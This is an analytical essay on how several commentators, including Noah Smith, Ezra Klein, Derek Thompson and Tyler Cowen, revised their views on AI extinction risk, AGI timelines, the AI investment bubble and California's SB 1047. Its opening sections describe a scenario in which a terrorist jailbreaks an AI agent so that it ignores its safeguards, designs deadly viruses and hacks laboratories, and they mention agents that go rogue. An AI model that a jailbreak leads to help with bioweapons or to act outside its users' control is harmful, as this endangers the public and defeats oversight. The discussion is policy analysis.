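He put AI-assisted bioterrorism first because it would be the easiest of the three. In his scenario, virology laboratories are largely automated. A terrorist jailbreaks a nearly cutting-edge model, tricking it into ignoring its safeguards. The terrorist has it design a hundred viruses, each ten times as contagious as Covid, fatal to 90 percent of those infected, and slow to cause symptoms, then has it hack into laboratories around the world to produce and release them.

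This scenario requires one person who wants everyone dead, not an AI with aims of its own or a factory full of robots. The competition between AI companies that protects the tractors doesn't help here, because a terrorist needs only one model with poor safeguards.

Smith's best evidence was a test reported by *Time*. Researchers from the Center for AI Safety, MIT's Media Lab and two other organizations wrote very difficult questions about what to do when laboratory procedures go wrong. Virologists with PhD-level training averaged 22.1 percent on questions in their own specialties, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8 percent. The result weakens his old comparison with a search engine, because experts learn this sort of troubleshooting largely through practice. But answering questions about laboratory work is much easier than making a virus that spreads.

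He also asked GPT-5.2, which is a weaker source. Its answer was that AI speeds up the work without removing the need to test a virus in the real world, and that one or a few "good enough" germs are a more realistic worry than a hundred perfect ones. Its answers put the chance of a catastrophe by this route as low but not negligible, and the chance of extinction as lower still, before its safeguards ended the conversation.

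Smith does not know whether his scenario is possible. He said he is not a biologist and planned to ask people who are. He was more confident that competition will push people out of laboratories wherever machines can do the work and check the results, because a laboratory that has people check each step will be slower than one that doesn't. He doubted that laboratories everywhere, including in China, would follow GPT-5.2's advice to keep humans involved in biology research.

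### From 1 percent to 10

Smith quantified the change in two interviews with Liron Shapira, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, who puts his own p(doom) at about 50 percent. The first was in December 2025. The second, in early 2026, appears in Shapira's *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!*.

In December, Smith put the chance of total extinction at 0.1 percent. In the second interview, he said that in December he would have put the chance of civilization collapsing at "one percent or something". His new figure of roughly 10 percent covers both extinction and collapse, so his estimate has risen about tenfold. The 0.1 percent is not comparable with the new figure because it covered only extinction. Shapira suggested 5 percent for a disaster from which nobody ever rebuilds, but Smith declined to give a number.

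He barely changed his estimate of the chance that a superintelligence will decide to kill us. He told Shapira that AI would develop from a chatbot into a genie and only later into a god, and that "a genie is more dangerous than a god." He used to assume that an AI able to work alone for long periods would also start to develop a will of its own and misbehave, which would frighten people into restricting it. Because of AI agents, he now thinks AI can become far more powerful and independent while still doing whatever its user asks. The economist Chad Jones had told him something similar. Jones once expected the best and worst effects of AI to arrive together, but now expects the worst to come first.

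In Smith's leading scenario, a teenager rejected by a girl decides that the human race should die. His jailbroken AI agents set up a shell company, propose changes to the Covid virus and order the modified viruses from a laboratory, and he spreads them in public places. Most of this, including the false identity and the unsuspecting laboratory, was in the Yudkowsky scenario that Smith dismissed in 2023, but in the new version a human wants it to happen. Shapira asked whether Yudkowsky deserved some credit for foreseeing agents. Smith said no, which seems ungenerous given how much of Yudkowsky's scenario he now uses. He thought Yudkowsky and his allies had increased the danger, because their exclusive focus on superintelligence made it much harder to warn policymakers about other threats.

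The 10 percent figure is poorly supported. Smith questioned several leading AI models, which first answered about 1.5 percent. By his own account, he "badgered" them with further considerations until their answers reached 10 percent and he could get them no higher. Arguing in only one direction and stopping at the highest answer mostly shows how far the models' answers can be pushed. He then looked at a 2023 study of forecasters, whose answers clustered around zero and around 10 percent, and concluded that society should act as if the second group were right. His reasons for worrying don't depend on the figure, though. Agents do carry out long tasks for whoever is using them, and laboratories are becoming more automated.

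Smith also said that news of AI agents going rogue lowers his p(doom), because an agent that doesn't do exactly as its user says might refuse to help a murderer. He compared such an agent to Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer credited with preventing a nuclear retaliation. He also argued that small accidents frighten people into acting before a large one happens. American authorities paid little attention to who was buying fertilizer until Timothy McVeigh used it to blow up a building.

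Safety research that makes models more obedient would make Smith's main scenario easier to carry out, unless it also teaches them when to refuse. Smith told Shapira that he would lower his estimate if he saw proof that agents are very hard to jailbreak, or evidence that a supervirus will always be extremely difficult to make.

He considers a 10 percent risk high enough to justify drastic action but does not know which action, and he said the question of a pause was beyond him. He is more certain about how to persuade officials. People he meets in Washington first ask whether he is "with the Yudkowsky people." He thinks officials act only on dangers that resemble something they have already seen, so a warning about superintelligence should begin with terrorists using AI agents. Smith's *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen* (March 2026) gives the AI companies the same advice. Smith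 believes the companies' fears are sincere, but that they could never coordinate a voluntary pause broad enough to matter, so he sees regulation as the remaining option.

He overstated when he told Shapira that policymakers have never taken drastic action against something that has never happened. In his own March post, he recalls that some of the scientists who invented recombinant DNA thought it might wipe out humanity and pushed for regulation, though no engineered epidemic had occurred. But they were respected scientists describing their own experiments, and Yudkowsky's critics in Washington do not see him that way.

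### Thompson: from railroads to electricity

Thompson changed his mind about AI investment. The investor Paul Kedrosky argued on Thompson's podcast in September 2025 that AI was an investment *bubble*, a boom in which people put far more into a business than it can earn, and which ends in a crash. Thompson later told him "you utterly convinced me" and said he had talked about the interview until he drove people crazy. The exchange appears in The Ringer's *Yes, AI Is a Bubble. There Is No Question* (2026).

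Even so, Thompson soon gathered the best counterarguments he had heard and published them on October 15 in *Why AI Is Not a Bubble* (Thompson, 2025). He distrusted how widely people agreed that AI was a bubble. By then, Jeff Bezos and the chairman of OpenAI's board were both calling it one.

When Kedrosky returned in March 2026, Thompson said he had changed his mind "a little bit," mainly because of the rise of agents. The next day, Thompson (2026) wrote in *Yes, AI Is a Bubble. There Is No Question*, a newsletter post named after Kedrosky's verdict, that the evidence for a bubble had grown both much stronger and much weaker. Forecasters expected private AI spending to pass an unprecedented $700 billion that year.

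Thompson (2026) made up his mind in April, in *The AI Vibe Shift Has Officially Arrived*. He wrote that the case for a bubble had been easy to make for much of 2025, because similar projects had often turned out to be bubbles and this was the largest yet. But the industry's biggest problem had since changed from too few customers to too little computing power to serve them. Skeptics liked to compare AI to the railroads of the nineteenth century, which repeatedly crashed the economy on the way to changing the world. Thompson now preferred to compare it to electricity in the early twentieth century, when builders struggled to keep up with demand and still caused enormous financial and political trouble.

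By late May many companies were alarmed at their AI bills. Thompson (2026), in *The AI Boom Has Entered Its 'Wait, Is This Worth It?' Era*, did not go back to his old view. He divided the boom into a period of spending ahead of revenue, which lasted until 2025, and an age of agents, which began at the end of that year. Elezea's *The Great AI Cost Panic of 2026* (2026) quotes his view that the backlash fitted a normal pattern, in which organizations spend too little on a new technology, then too much, then cut back too sharply.

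A shortage in one spring can't show that hundreds of billions of dollars will earn a return over ten years, and Thompson allowed for this by writing that AI was not a bubble "for now." Strong demand also doesn't make a technology dangerous. But as Yglesias pointed out in 2024, some people were calm about AI because they thought it was a bubble, and if they stop believing that, they need another reason to be calm.

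Thompson's April post sounds more alarmed than the book he wrote with Klein, where the danger was an unfair division of the gains. He described AI companies moving from speed to "paranoid caution." Anthropic had just withheld its Mythos model from the public, and Thompson, who was concerned about hacking, wrote that the company's safeguards did not seem sufficient to prevent something catastrophic if hundreds of millions of people got hold of the model at once. He has not given a p(doom) in these posts, and Thompson (2026), in *The Doomsday Scenario for AI and Jobs*, described a debate split between "outrageous extremes," people who call AI vaporware and people who expect it to destroy the world within a year.

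### Klein: start with the children

In October 2025 Klein interviewed Eliezer Yudkowsky on The Ezra Klein Show, soon after Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* summarizes their thesis as the claim that AI companies are trying to build something smarter than humans at everything and that life on Earth will end if they succeed. The episode notes describe Yudkowsky as about as afraid as a person can be and include the question of what makes him so certain. This is a normal way to introduce a guest and isn't evidence that Klein agreed with him.

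Klein gave his own opinion two months later, as a guest on the podcast *The Last Invention*. In the transcript, StationLM's *Ezra Klein on the Uncertain Politics of A.I* (2025), he said he took the possibility of extinction seriously. But he did not believe in a *fast takeoff*, in which an AI improves itself into a "machine god" within a night or a few months. He thought the world had too much friction for that and that the scenario relied on too many assumptions. He also did not think that stopping AI, as Yudkowsky wanted, was possible or plausible, or "necessarily even desirable."

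Klein was more afraid that people would gradually hand their decisions to AI, with each step making sense at the time. After 20 to 40 years, or sooner, large parts of society would be out of human control, run by systems nobody understands. He also feared that people would lose the ability to do things for themselves. Someone who lets AI write a first draft, for example, misses the thinking that goes into writing one. Klein counted these outcomes as forms of existential risk, though he thought most would not end in extinction.

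In 2023 he wanted governments to slow AI down by demanding that companies understand their models. He now said that the most effective way to take extinction seriously was to focus on something else. He gave two main reasons.

The first was that people had got used to AI. They cheat on homework with it and ask it about their love lives. Klein had just sent ChatGPT a photo of his messy desk and received very helpful advice. As the technology becomes more familiar, it gets harder to believe that it will kill everyone. He found this ironic, because the people who warned about extinction had also predicted that AI would spread into everything.

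The second was that governments need practice. He said hardly anyone thinks seven-year-olds should have unregulated AI companions, and that if society can't regulate those, it has no hope of managing superintelligence. He compared it to lifting hand weights before attempting a world-record deadlift. His own list began with testing new systems and finding out what is going on inside the companies, followed by strict limits and age checks for children, and then the effects on jobs.

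He had also become more pessimistic about the people in charge. Policymakers told him they wanted AI to be fast, safe and "ours," but he observed that beating China always came first. Company leaders who cared deeply about safety had persuaded themselves that winning was the safest course.

Klein's argument for practice assumes there is time for it, and he admitted that it would fail if a fast takeoff were likely. Smith's virus scenario is a harder case for him because it could happen without either a fast takeoff or a slow surrender. A terrorist could use an AI agent to make a virus while Congress was still debating chatbots for children. Klein did say that he worried more about threats such as terrorists than about an AI with murderous plans of its own, but of the measures he listed, only testing new models would do much about them.

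Klein also views accidents differently from Smith. Smith hopes small accidents will alert people to the danger, while Klein worries that a large one would produce bad rules. They can both be right if the first serious accident is small enough. The podcast's host asked Klein about the investor Marc Andreessen, who says that fear stifled nuclear power and should not be allowed to stifle AI. Klein agreed that governments overregulate nuclear power, but said the clampdown followed Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, when frightened people had no patience for comparing reactors with coal plants. He predicted that Andreessen's approach would in practice slow AI down, because the public would demand a similar clampdown after a disaster.

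In early October 2026 Klein interviewed two people with sharply different views of AI. One was David Robinson, who had led the team that wrote OpenAI's safety documents and had just resigned. According to Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff*, Robinson was skeptical of both the enthusiasts and the doomers when he joined OpenAI in 2023. By the time he left, he could not dismiss the arguments that AI poses a catastrophic risk, and he wants government to treat advanced AI much as it treats nuclear power or aviation.

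Then, on October 9, Klein interviewed Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist. Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a *normal technology*, one that will spread and be governed much as electricity or the internet was. The notes for The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026) call their essay "extremely influential" and say that Klein wanted to hear that perspective.

Klein's choice of guest shows what he is curious about, which may not be what he believes. The previous December, he had described his own views as "soft and fluid." He said then that Americans already know they need more power lines and still don't build them, and that he had never heard a good explanation of how AI would solve that kind of problem. That is close to Narayanan's position. But in the same conversation he called AI an "event horizon" and said it had already begun to change society fundamentally,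 which is hard to reconcile with calling it normal.

### The others

Pethokoukis had not come round to tighter control by May 2026, when he recoiled from the idea of drug-style approval for AI models.

It is harder to tell whether Cowen and Yglesias have grown more worried. Cowen challenged people who predict disaster but don't expect markets to fall in October 2024, long before agents changed Smith's mind. In July 2026 he interviewed the economist Daron Acemoglu for Conversations with Tyler. The episode, *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite*, was partly about whether open-source models reduce the worry about centralized power, but Cowen was there to draw out Acemoglu's opinions, so the topics don't show what Cowen thinks. In his 2026 reply to Cowen, Yglesias discussed the investments that worried people recommend and didn't make clear how worried he was himself.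 Neither the interview nor Yglesias's reply was a response to the 1,134 insiders who asked in July 2026 for a way to slow AI down.

Piper and Mowshowitz had less distance to travel, because both were writing about the dangers of advanced AI well before agents arrived.

| Author | Position in 2023 or 2024 | Position at latest date | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith | 2023: language models have no plausible way to end humanity | Early 2026: about a 10 percent chance of extinction or collapse, most likely through an engineered virus | Agents can write and run code, and will work for a long time on whatever a user asks |
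| Thompson | First clear view came later, in September 2025: AI is a bubble | April and May 2026: AI is not a bubble for now | Customers want more computing power than companies can supply |
| Klein | 2023: governments should slow AI by setting standards for the models | December 2025: extinction is a serious possibility, but rules on nearer problems should come first | People have grown used to AI, and governments need practice at regulating it |
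| Cowen | 2023: nobody can forecast the effects of AI, so go ahead | October 2024: people who predict disaster should expect markets to fall first | If no investor will ever be persuaded, the case for disaster is probably weak |
| Pethokoukis | 2023: faster progress makes society safer | May 2026: grade AI models, but don't make companies ask permission | Growth pays for safety and resilience, as he argued in January 2025 |
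| Yglesias | August 2024: the debate depends on whether superintelligence is near, which he left open | 2026: worried people mostly give bullish investment advice; no estimate of the danger himself | Four years of rapid progress do not guarantee a fifth, as he wrote in 2024 |

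## How soon do they expect human-level AI, and is government ready for it?

In July 2023, Klein was still skeptical about AGI and told 80,000 Hours that he was waiting to see whether the next generation of models would be a big step up. On March 4, 2025, the *New York Times* published his podcast interview with Ben Buchanan, who had advised the Biden White House on AI, as *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming*. In it, Klein urged listeners to question any belief that AGI wasn't coming.

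### Two or three years, and no plan

Klein said that conversations about AI policy start from the premise that perhaps the most transformative technology in human history will arrive within two or three years, which is between March 2027 and March 2028 if counted from March 2025. The journalist Timothy Lee (2025) reported in *Nobody knows what to do about AGI* that Buchanan had a looser forecast, with transformative AI probably arriving before the end of the decade. Such forecasts are hard to score because "transformative" describes a technology's effect on society, and a model could do most office work for some time before it had that effect.

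Klein didn't distance himself from the shorter timeline. He said there was a good chance that people looking back on this era would think AI was the thing that mattered. In *Ezra Klein's new take on AGI*, Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of language models, complained that Klein was too certain AGI was close. They disagreed only about the date, since Marcus also thought AGI would matter a great deal when it came.

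Klein was more frustrated than alarmed. He said people tell him that something enormous is about to happen, then give vague answers when he asks what to do about it. As he summarized Buchanan's account, the Biden administration had done very little to hold AI back. It had asked companies to share safety data, and everything was voluntary. Klein asked whether the policy debate was about anything if the technology was so big and nobody could say what to do beyond restricting chip exports.

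Buchanan answered that officials need to understand what they are doing before they act. He saw no contradiction between expecting a transformative technology soon and not having a 14-point plan for 2027 or 2028. His colleagues had restricted chip sales to gain time and set up the AI Safety Institute, a government body for studying advanced models, so that the next administration would have something to build on. In that exchange, Klein was asking for more than this.

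Buchanan's humility is reasonable about the details of a law, but it is hard to reconcile with a short timeline. A new agency needs years to hire people and learn its job, so if AGI is two or three years away, officials who wait until they understand it will start work after it arrives. The foundation he described also depended on successors who had no obligation to keep it.

The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* cites the Buchanan interview and objects instead that talk of an approaching AGI gives governments an excuse to do nothing about the AI that already affects people. This criticism only partly applies to Klein, because by the end of 2025 he wanted to regulate present uses first, starting with children's chatbots.

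### Cowen proposes layoffs

Klein recorded his conversation with Cowen on March 7, three days after the Buchanan interview came out. Cowen asked what the federal government should do to prepare for AGI and suggested an answer: "We should just lay off people, right?" He called this step one, then conceded it might be step two or three. At the time, Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) was firing federal workers. Some people defended the firings as preparation for AGI, and Cowen guessed perhaps a fifth of those involved believed it.

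Cowen made two arguments, according to the Conversations with Tyler transcript. The first was a comparison with business. Midjourney, which makes an AI image generator, had eight employees at the peak of its innovation, and Sam Altman of OpenAI expected that one person would be able to run a billion-dollar company. Cowen thought two or three people was more likely, but he saw no reason why large parts of the government couldn't keep the same leaders and employ far fewer staff. His second argument was that Washington had spent at least fifty years adding one awkward fix to another, which the political scientist Steven Teles calls *kludgeocracy*, and that careful reformers had made little difference. Cowen saw no alternative to doing some things that hurt and letting later administrations repair the damage over eight to twelve years.

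Klein replied that the government first had to decide what it wanted the AI to do. He also expected AI to create work before it removed any. He thought that within five to ten years, AI tools would propose drug molecules much more likely to succeed in trials. Testing them would take more laboratory animals and human volunteers, which are already hard to get. If AI produced better designs for solar panels or geothermal wells, the government's ability to issue permits would matter more.

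Cowen was happy to give the Food and Drug Administration more staff if it needed them, as long as other agencies shrank. Klein partly agreed. He called the civil service rules archaic and said they made it much too hard to hire, fire and reorganize. But he wanted to see the AI working before anyone lost a job to it, and he doubted that the Social Security Administration could copy a three-person company by 2027. He also knew people at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau who used to recover money for scam victims, and DOGE was pushing such people out just as AI was about to make scams easier.

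Cowen then asked whether Klein could support a foreign aid agency that, five years on, gave away more money with 350 employees "plus AGI". Klein said he could imagine it. He described a scenario in which, by 2028, there is "something we're willing to call AGI", and it works out which programs do the most good per dollar, as the charity evaluator GiveWell does now. But he said people would still have to give the vaccinations. He added that the AGI did very little in Cowen's example, and that a government that wanted a leaner agency devoted to public health could already create one.

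The five years and the 2028 date come from a thought experiment, so neither man should be quoted as forecasting them. They didn't define AGI, but they seem to have meant software that can do a government department's analysis and paperwork, which is a lower bar than an AI that can do all intellectual work.

Klein had the stronger argument about staffing. Midjourney can choose its product and turn customers away, while the Social Security Administration has to pay everyone who qualifies. On Cowen's schedule, if AGI arrives in three years and the repairs take eight to twelve, the government will be only half rebuilt by then and will have lost many of the people who knew how its systems worked. Klein wanted to see the AI working first, but then the government would start reorganizing only after AGI was in use, and he had just complained to Buchanan that nobody was getting ready.

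### Yglesias: politics by 2028

In May 2025, Yglesias wrote in Slow Boring's *Politicians need to take AI progress seriously* that by 2028 concern about AI might overshadow many of the issues that seemed crucial at the time. He left open how the technology would develop. Progress might stall, run away into a singularity or a global catastrophe, or bring a "normal" economic transformation with large gains and large losses. He wrote mainly about the last possibility because good policy would make a huge difference to it.

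Yglesias used Vice President JD Vance as an example of bad policy thinking. The *Times* columnist Ross Douthat had asked Vance how people would respond to feeling obsolete. Vance answered that forecasters in the 1970s expected cash machines to wipe out bank tellers, but that there are more tellers today than when the machines arrived. Yglesias pointed out that teller employment peaked in 2007 and had since fallen by about half. He concluded only that it is hard to predict when a technology will replace people, not that the old forecasters were right.

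Vance also imagined truck drivers getting more sleep and handling the last few miles while software drove the highway. Yglesias wrote that driverless taxis already operate in several American cities, so there is no particular technical reason to keep a person for the last mile. He argued that self-driving trucks are valuable because they don't need drivers, and added that Vance would never accept "it raises productivity" as a defense of moving car-parts factories to Mexico.

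He thinks politicians have to deal with downsides that an engineer can dismiss. House fires seem a minor problem today because people set up fire departments and wrote building codes. Self-driving cars could make traffic worse by making long drives more bearable. The remedy, charging drivers to use crowded roads, is well known, but New York had a major political fight over even a limited version.

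His most original point was that AI could make the country richer and still bankrupt Social Security and Medicare sooner. Fewer workers could produce more, which could make it much easier to support retired people. But payroll taxes fund these programs, and payroll could shrink relative to the economy.

The following figures are an illustration with invented numbers. They assume a payroll tax of 15 percent and benefits that stay the same.

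| Case | Output | Wages | Payroll tax | Benefits | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 50 | 7.50 | 7.50 | 0 |
| Output rises, wages fall | 130 | 40 | 6.00 | 7.50 | −1.50 |
| Output rises, wages rise slowly | 130 | 55 | 8.25 | 7.50 | +0.75 |

In the second case, the country is 30 percent richer but can't pay its pensioners from the tax meant for them, which Yglesias called a "dumb, avoidable problem." The gap is only a little over 1 percent of output, so the country could easily cover it, but Congress would have to tax something besides wages.

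The third case shows a gap in his argument. Wages fall from 50 percent of output to about 42 percent, the relative decline he worried about, yet the tax brings in more than before. The programs' finances depend on whether payroll keeps up with the benefits they owe, so a falling wage share doesn't produce a shortfall by itself. Benefits would probably rise too as pay and medical costs rose, so the surplus might not last.

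Representative Greg Casar, writing in The American Prospect, has since called on Congress to tax AI now. Such a tax could replace some of the lost payroll revenue, though it would discourage companies from using tools that make the country richer. Yglesias preferred taxing pollution and other harms, and taxing useful activity more lightly.

He also expected AI to create new shortages. When workers in one industry become more productive, their pay rises, and employers elsewhere have to pay more to keep workers who are no more productive. Economists call this *Baumol's cost disease*. Because AI will affect office work first, Yglesias thought building costs might soar. AI would also do nothing about the rules that limit housing in the most expensive cities, so people could have unlimited digital entertainment but be unable to afford a place to live.

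This worry about the cost disease partly conflicts with the one about payroll, because the cost disease works through rising pay, while Social Security runs short if total pay falls. Both could happen if AI enriched some workers and displaced many others, but displaced office workers might also look for construction jobs and hold down wages there.

Yglesias ended by admitting to "a bit of a trick." After warning of a great upheaval, he had recommended taxing harms and removing costly rules, which he had already favored ten or fifteen years earlier. He still favored both, but wrote that his ideas weren't good or creative enough. He didn't know how to raise taxes if human labor lost much of its value, or what copyright should mean once anyone can generate a passable video. A reader recalled that in 2015 he had told people to be terrified that robots *wouldn't* take their jobs, because productivity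 would then stagnate, whereas by 2025 he was asking how to pay for pensions if robots replaced workers.

The age of his remedies is only a weak objection to them, since road pricing, for example, would help whether people or computers do the driving. But someone who thought AI was mostly hype could accept nearly all of them, so the essay gives little idea of what a government that believes the 2028 forecast should do differently.

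### What should AI be for?

A year later, Klein tried to answer the sort of question he had put to Buchanan. His column ran in the *Times* on May 31, 2026, as *We Have to Take the Future of A.I. Into Our Own Hands*, according to New Savanna's *A Public Agenda for AI* (2026). In the syndicated version, *There's something else we should be worrying about*, Klein wrote that public debate had concentrated on preventing harms such as mass job loss, surveillance, bioweapons and systems that escape human control. He called those dangers real, or at least plausible, and thought policies against them were essential. But he said hardly anyone was asking how AI could benefit the public, and he didn't expect the benefits to come by themselves.

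He argued that AI needs data, financing and computing power before it can solve a public problem. To show the need for data, he cited AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Its designers could build it only because the National Science Foundation had begun funding a laborious database of protein structures in the 1970s. He wanted the government to fund more such collections and to clean up its own records. Officials in Alberta had found that AI made that cleanup much faster.

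Financing matters because companies follow paying customers, so few will look for a cure for a rare disease. Klein proposed that the government copy Operation Warp Speed by naming the drug it wanted and guaranteeing a market for it, provided that patients got fair access. He also wanted AI to search for better battery materials and new uses for old drugs. Microsoft and a federal laboratory had already used AI to screen more than 32 million materials for a battery electrolyte, but he thought such projects were secondary to the AI companies' pursuit of corporate clients.

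Goldman Sachs can afford far more computing power than public universities can. In December 2024, Klyman, Bao and colleagues reported in *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* that companies had more than 1,000 times as much as universities and that no university could build a frontier system to match industry's. Klein wanted the government to buy computing power for public purposes and keep it affordable for universities and agencies. Dean Ball, who is much warier of regulation than Klein, had similarly argued for publicly accessible research computing in Hyperdimensional's *The Case for Public AI Infrastructure*.

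Klein also suggested that the public might directly control at least one frontier model. Research funders, universities and supercomputing centers in Switzerland set a smaller precedent by building a model called Apertus. Schneier on Security's *Separating AI’s Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (2026) calls it the best example of AI development in the democratic public interest. But keeping up with the frontier is much harder than building one good model. In 2023, Klein told 80,000 Hours that a national budget could cover the cost and that finding the engineers would be harder.

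He had asked for AI "for the public good" in that interview too, when he complained that chatbots were getting more attention than scientific systems because they had a clearer path to profit. The idea doesn't depend on when AGI comes, so a reader who thinks his 2025 forecast was wrong could still support most of the column. Many of his best examples in 2026 were specialized tools, such as a Mayo Clinic system that can detect pancreatic cancer on a scan up to three years before clinicians see it.

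The plan depends on a capable government, and Klein has spent years documenting how hard that is to get. It also depends on who is in charge. Klein imagined a "digital concierge" that would use the Internal Revenue Service's income data to help people with their taxes, then guide them to other public services. He noted in the same passage that President Trump had ended Direct File, the agency's free filing program. A president who can do that can also close a public AI model or change its purpose. A system with access to every citizen's income would also be useful for the surveillance that Klein fears.

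### The forecasts in December 2026

Klein's window of two to three years doesn't open until March 2027, so it is too early to say that he was wrong. The evidence since his prediction has mostly favored him over those who thought him too certain. In early 2026 he interviewed Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In his introduction to Hard Fork's rebroadcast of the interview, *How Fast Will A.I. Agents Rip Through the Economy?* (2026), he said that the models everyone had been waiting for "are here now," meaning agents that could program faster and better than most coders. An index of software company shares had fallen by 20 percent. Excellent engineers who had been skeptical of AI hype were writing to him that they didn't see how their jobs could exist in a year or two. He couldn't tell whether the agents were making people more productive or just busier.

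Clark, whose company sells one of these agents, told Klein that the agent had taken about ten minutes to build a simulation that would probably take a skilled programmer hours or even days. As of December 2026, agents often finish software jobs of that size. In May, an OpenAI model disproved a mathematical conjecture that had stood for 80 years, and Klein used the result in his column to explain what AI is good at. The model could apply a distant branch of mathematics to the problem and try approaches that people would have found too laborious.

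Whether this is AGI depends on the definition. These successes came in programming and mathematics, where, unlike in much other intellectual work, a computer can often check the answer. Klein was still asking in October 2026 what kind of technology AI is. The question in the notes to his interview with Arvind Narayanan on The Ezra Klein Show is whether AI is a kind of "alien mind" or close enough to past inventions that people already have a road map.

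The others made less specific forecasts. Smith warned in early 2026 about something smarter than people but didn't name a year. Thompson rejected both extremes of the debate, which leaves many possible positions between them.

Yglesias's political forecast seems to be coming true sooner than he expected, though AI may still not crowd out the other issues by 2028. By May 2026, according to Klein, AI was polling very badly, some places had banned data centers, and Pope Leo XIV had devoted his first encyclical to the technology's dangers. In the StationLM transcript from December 2025, Klein said he had spoken to several Democrats who might run for president in 2028, and that they expected dangerous disruption in the job market but weren't sure they had a good policy for it.

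Klein was sure in that conversation that AI would eventually put people out of work. He compared it to two kinds of immigrant labor that economists distinguish, workers who do jobs that would otherwise go undone and workers who compete for existing jobs. AI companies train their models to imitate what people already do, so he expected employers to use AI largely to replace workers. Yet he thought it made no sense to prepare now for the end of wage labor. A fall in software shares and a few worried emails are not enough evidence to predict how many jobs will be lost, and the bank teller example is a reason to wait before dismissing forecasts that seem to have failed.

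### More rules or better government?

These writers all think the government is unprepared, but for different tasks. Yglesias worried about taxes, Klein about putting discoveries to use, and Ball about national security. Cowen thought the government was too weighed down by old rules and staff to adapt at all. Currier (2026), in *A.I. Is a National Security Risk. We Aren’t Doing Nearly Enough*, quotes a *Times* op-ed of May 4, 2026 by Ball and a co-author from the other party, both of whom had guided AI policy in the White House. They wrote that AI posed immediate risks to national security, that the country lacked a strong plan, and that Washington lacked urgency.

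Much of this work doesn't require new rules for AI developers. Congress can change what it taxes, and agencies can run drug trials faster or clean up their data. On those subjects, the claim that government is unprepared is an argument for better public administration.

The case for a better-prepared government becomes an argument for regulation when officials need information that only the companies have. In December 2025, Klein wanted officials to know what was happening inside the AI labs, including whether the labs were secure against Chinese spies. However well organized officials are, they can't learn this without the companies' cooperation or a law that compels disclosure. They also need enough expertise to understand what the companies send them.

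Ball has warned, in Wiblin's summary, that early rules may target the wrong problem, with the wrong tools, through the wrong institutions. He feared, for example, that AI interests would capture the regulators. More staff would help an agency choose the right problem and tools, but the industry could still capture a larger agency.

A short timeline makes quick, simple rules more attractive. Companies already employ people who understand their models, so a duty to report test results could take effect long before Congress rewrote the civil service rules. If officials had to judge each model safe before its release, the government would soon need many more experts. Anyone who wants that requirement has to show both that the government can find those experts and that the harm from a bad model would be too fast or too large to repair afterward, and a forecast of when AGI will arrive doesn't establish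 either.

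## How did they respond to California's bills SB 1047 and SB 53?

Scott Wiener, who represents San Francisco in California's state senate, became known for making it easier to build homes. Scott Alexander credits him in Astral Codex Ten with the law that lets homeowners add a small second home to their lots. Wiener also wrote California's two main bills on frontier AI safety. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, on September 29, 2024, and signed the second, SB 53, exactly a year later.

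Dean Ball wrote a widely shared attack on SB 1047 even though he admired Senator Wiener's housing record. A reader who also admired that record commented that Wiener, like many on the left, favored regulation by instinct despite what it had done to the housing market.

Wiener told Kelsey Piper in a July 2024 interview for her Vox newsletter that the idea for the bill came out of dinners and salons with AI engineers and start-up founders in early 2023. Two of the bill's three sponsors, the Center for AI Safety and the youth organization Encode Justice, cared mainly about the dangers of AI. The third, a progressive nonprofit called Economic Security Project Action, wanted a public computing cluster for researchers, and the sponsors combined the two sets of goals.

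### How SB 1047 worked

Under the version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) that reached Newsom, a developer training a new model had duties only if the training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations and the computing cost more than $100 million. A company that further trained, or *fine-tuned*, somebody else's covered model became the responsible developer of the result if it spent more than $10 million on the fine-tuning and passed a lower computing threshold.

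The bill's two main thresholds, 10²⁶ operations and $100 million, coincide when computing costs $1 per 10¹⁸ operations. Once computing became cheaper than that, the bill would not have covered a model trained with just over 10²⁶ operations, because training it would have cost less than $100 million. Over time, the bill would have covered only larger and larger training runs, even if smaller models were catching up in ability. Starting in 2027, a state agency could have changed the computing threshold, but not the dollar threshold.

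Before training a covered model, the developer had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety plan. The plan had to explain how the developer would test for "critical harm" and when it would shut the model down. The public would get a copy with secrets redacted, and the state's attorney general could request the full version.

Before releasing the model, the developer had to test whether it could cause or "materially enable" a critical harm, keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to add safeguards. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model. After release, the developer had to undergo a yearly outside audit, have a senior executive sign a yearly compliance statement, and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

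The final text of SB 1047 kept the first draft's threshold for critical harm, a disaster on the scale of mass casualties or $500 million in damage, but excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. This exclusion allowed for Noah Smith's 2023 argument that a chatbot only repeats what a search engine can find.

Only the attorney general could sue under SB 1047's main provisions. A court could order a company to stop what it was doing or to pay damages. If a violation hurt someone, damaged property or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the court could also fine the company up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for a later violation. If that computing cost $100 million, the maximum fines would be $10 million for the first violation and $30 million for a later one.

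SB 1047 let the attorney general go to court before anyone was hurt, which made it closer to licensing than ordinary liability is. But it did not create a license, because no official had to approve a model in advance.

SB 1047 was considerably tougher before August 2024, when Wiener adopted many of the changes that the AI company Anthropic had requested in July. Kohler (2024) describes the main ones in *All Eyes on Sacramento*. Developers would have to take "reasonable care" instead of providing "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe. The amendments also removed criminal penalties for perjury, limited what the state could do before any harm occurred, and replaced a planned regulator, the Frontier Model Division, with a nine-member board. Wiener told Lawfare that he was "not wedded" to the division, which had caused a lot of anxiety.

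### Ball and Mowshowitz on the first draft

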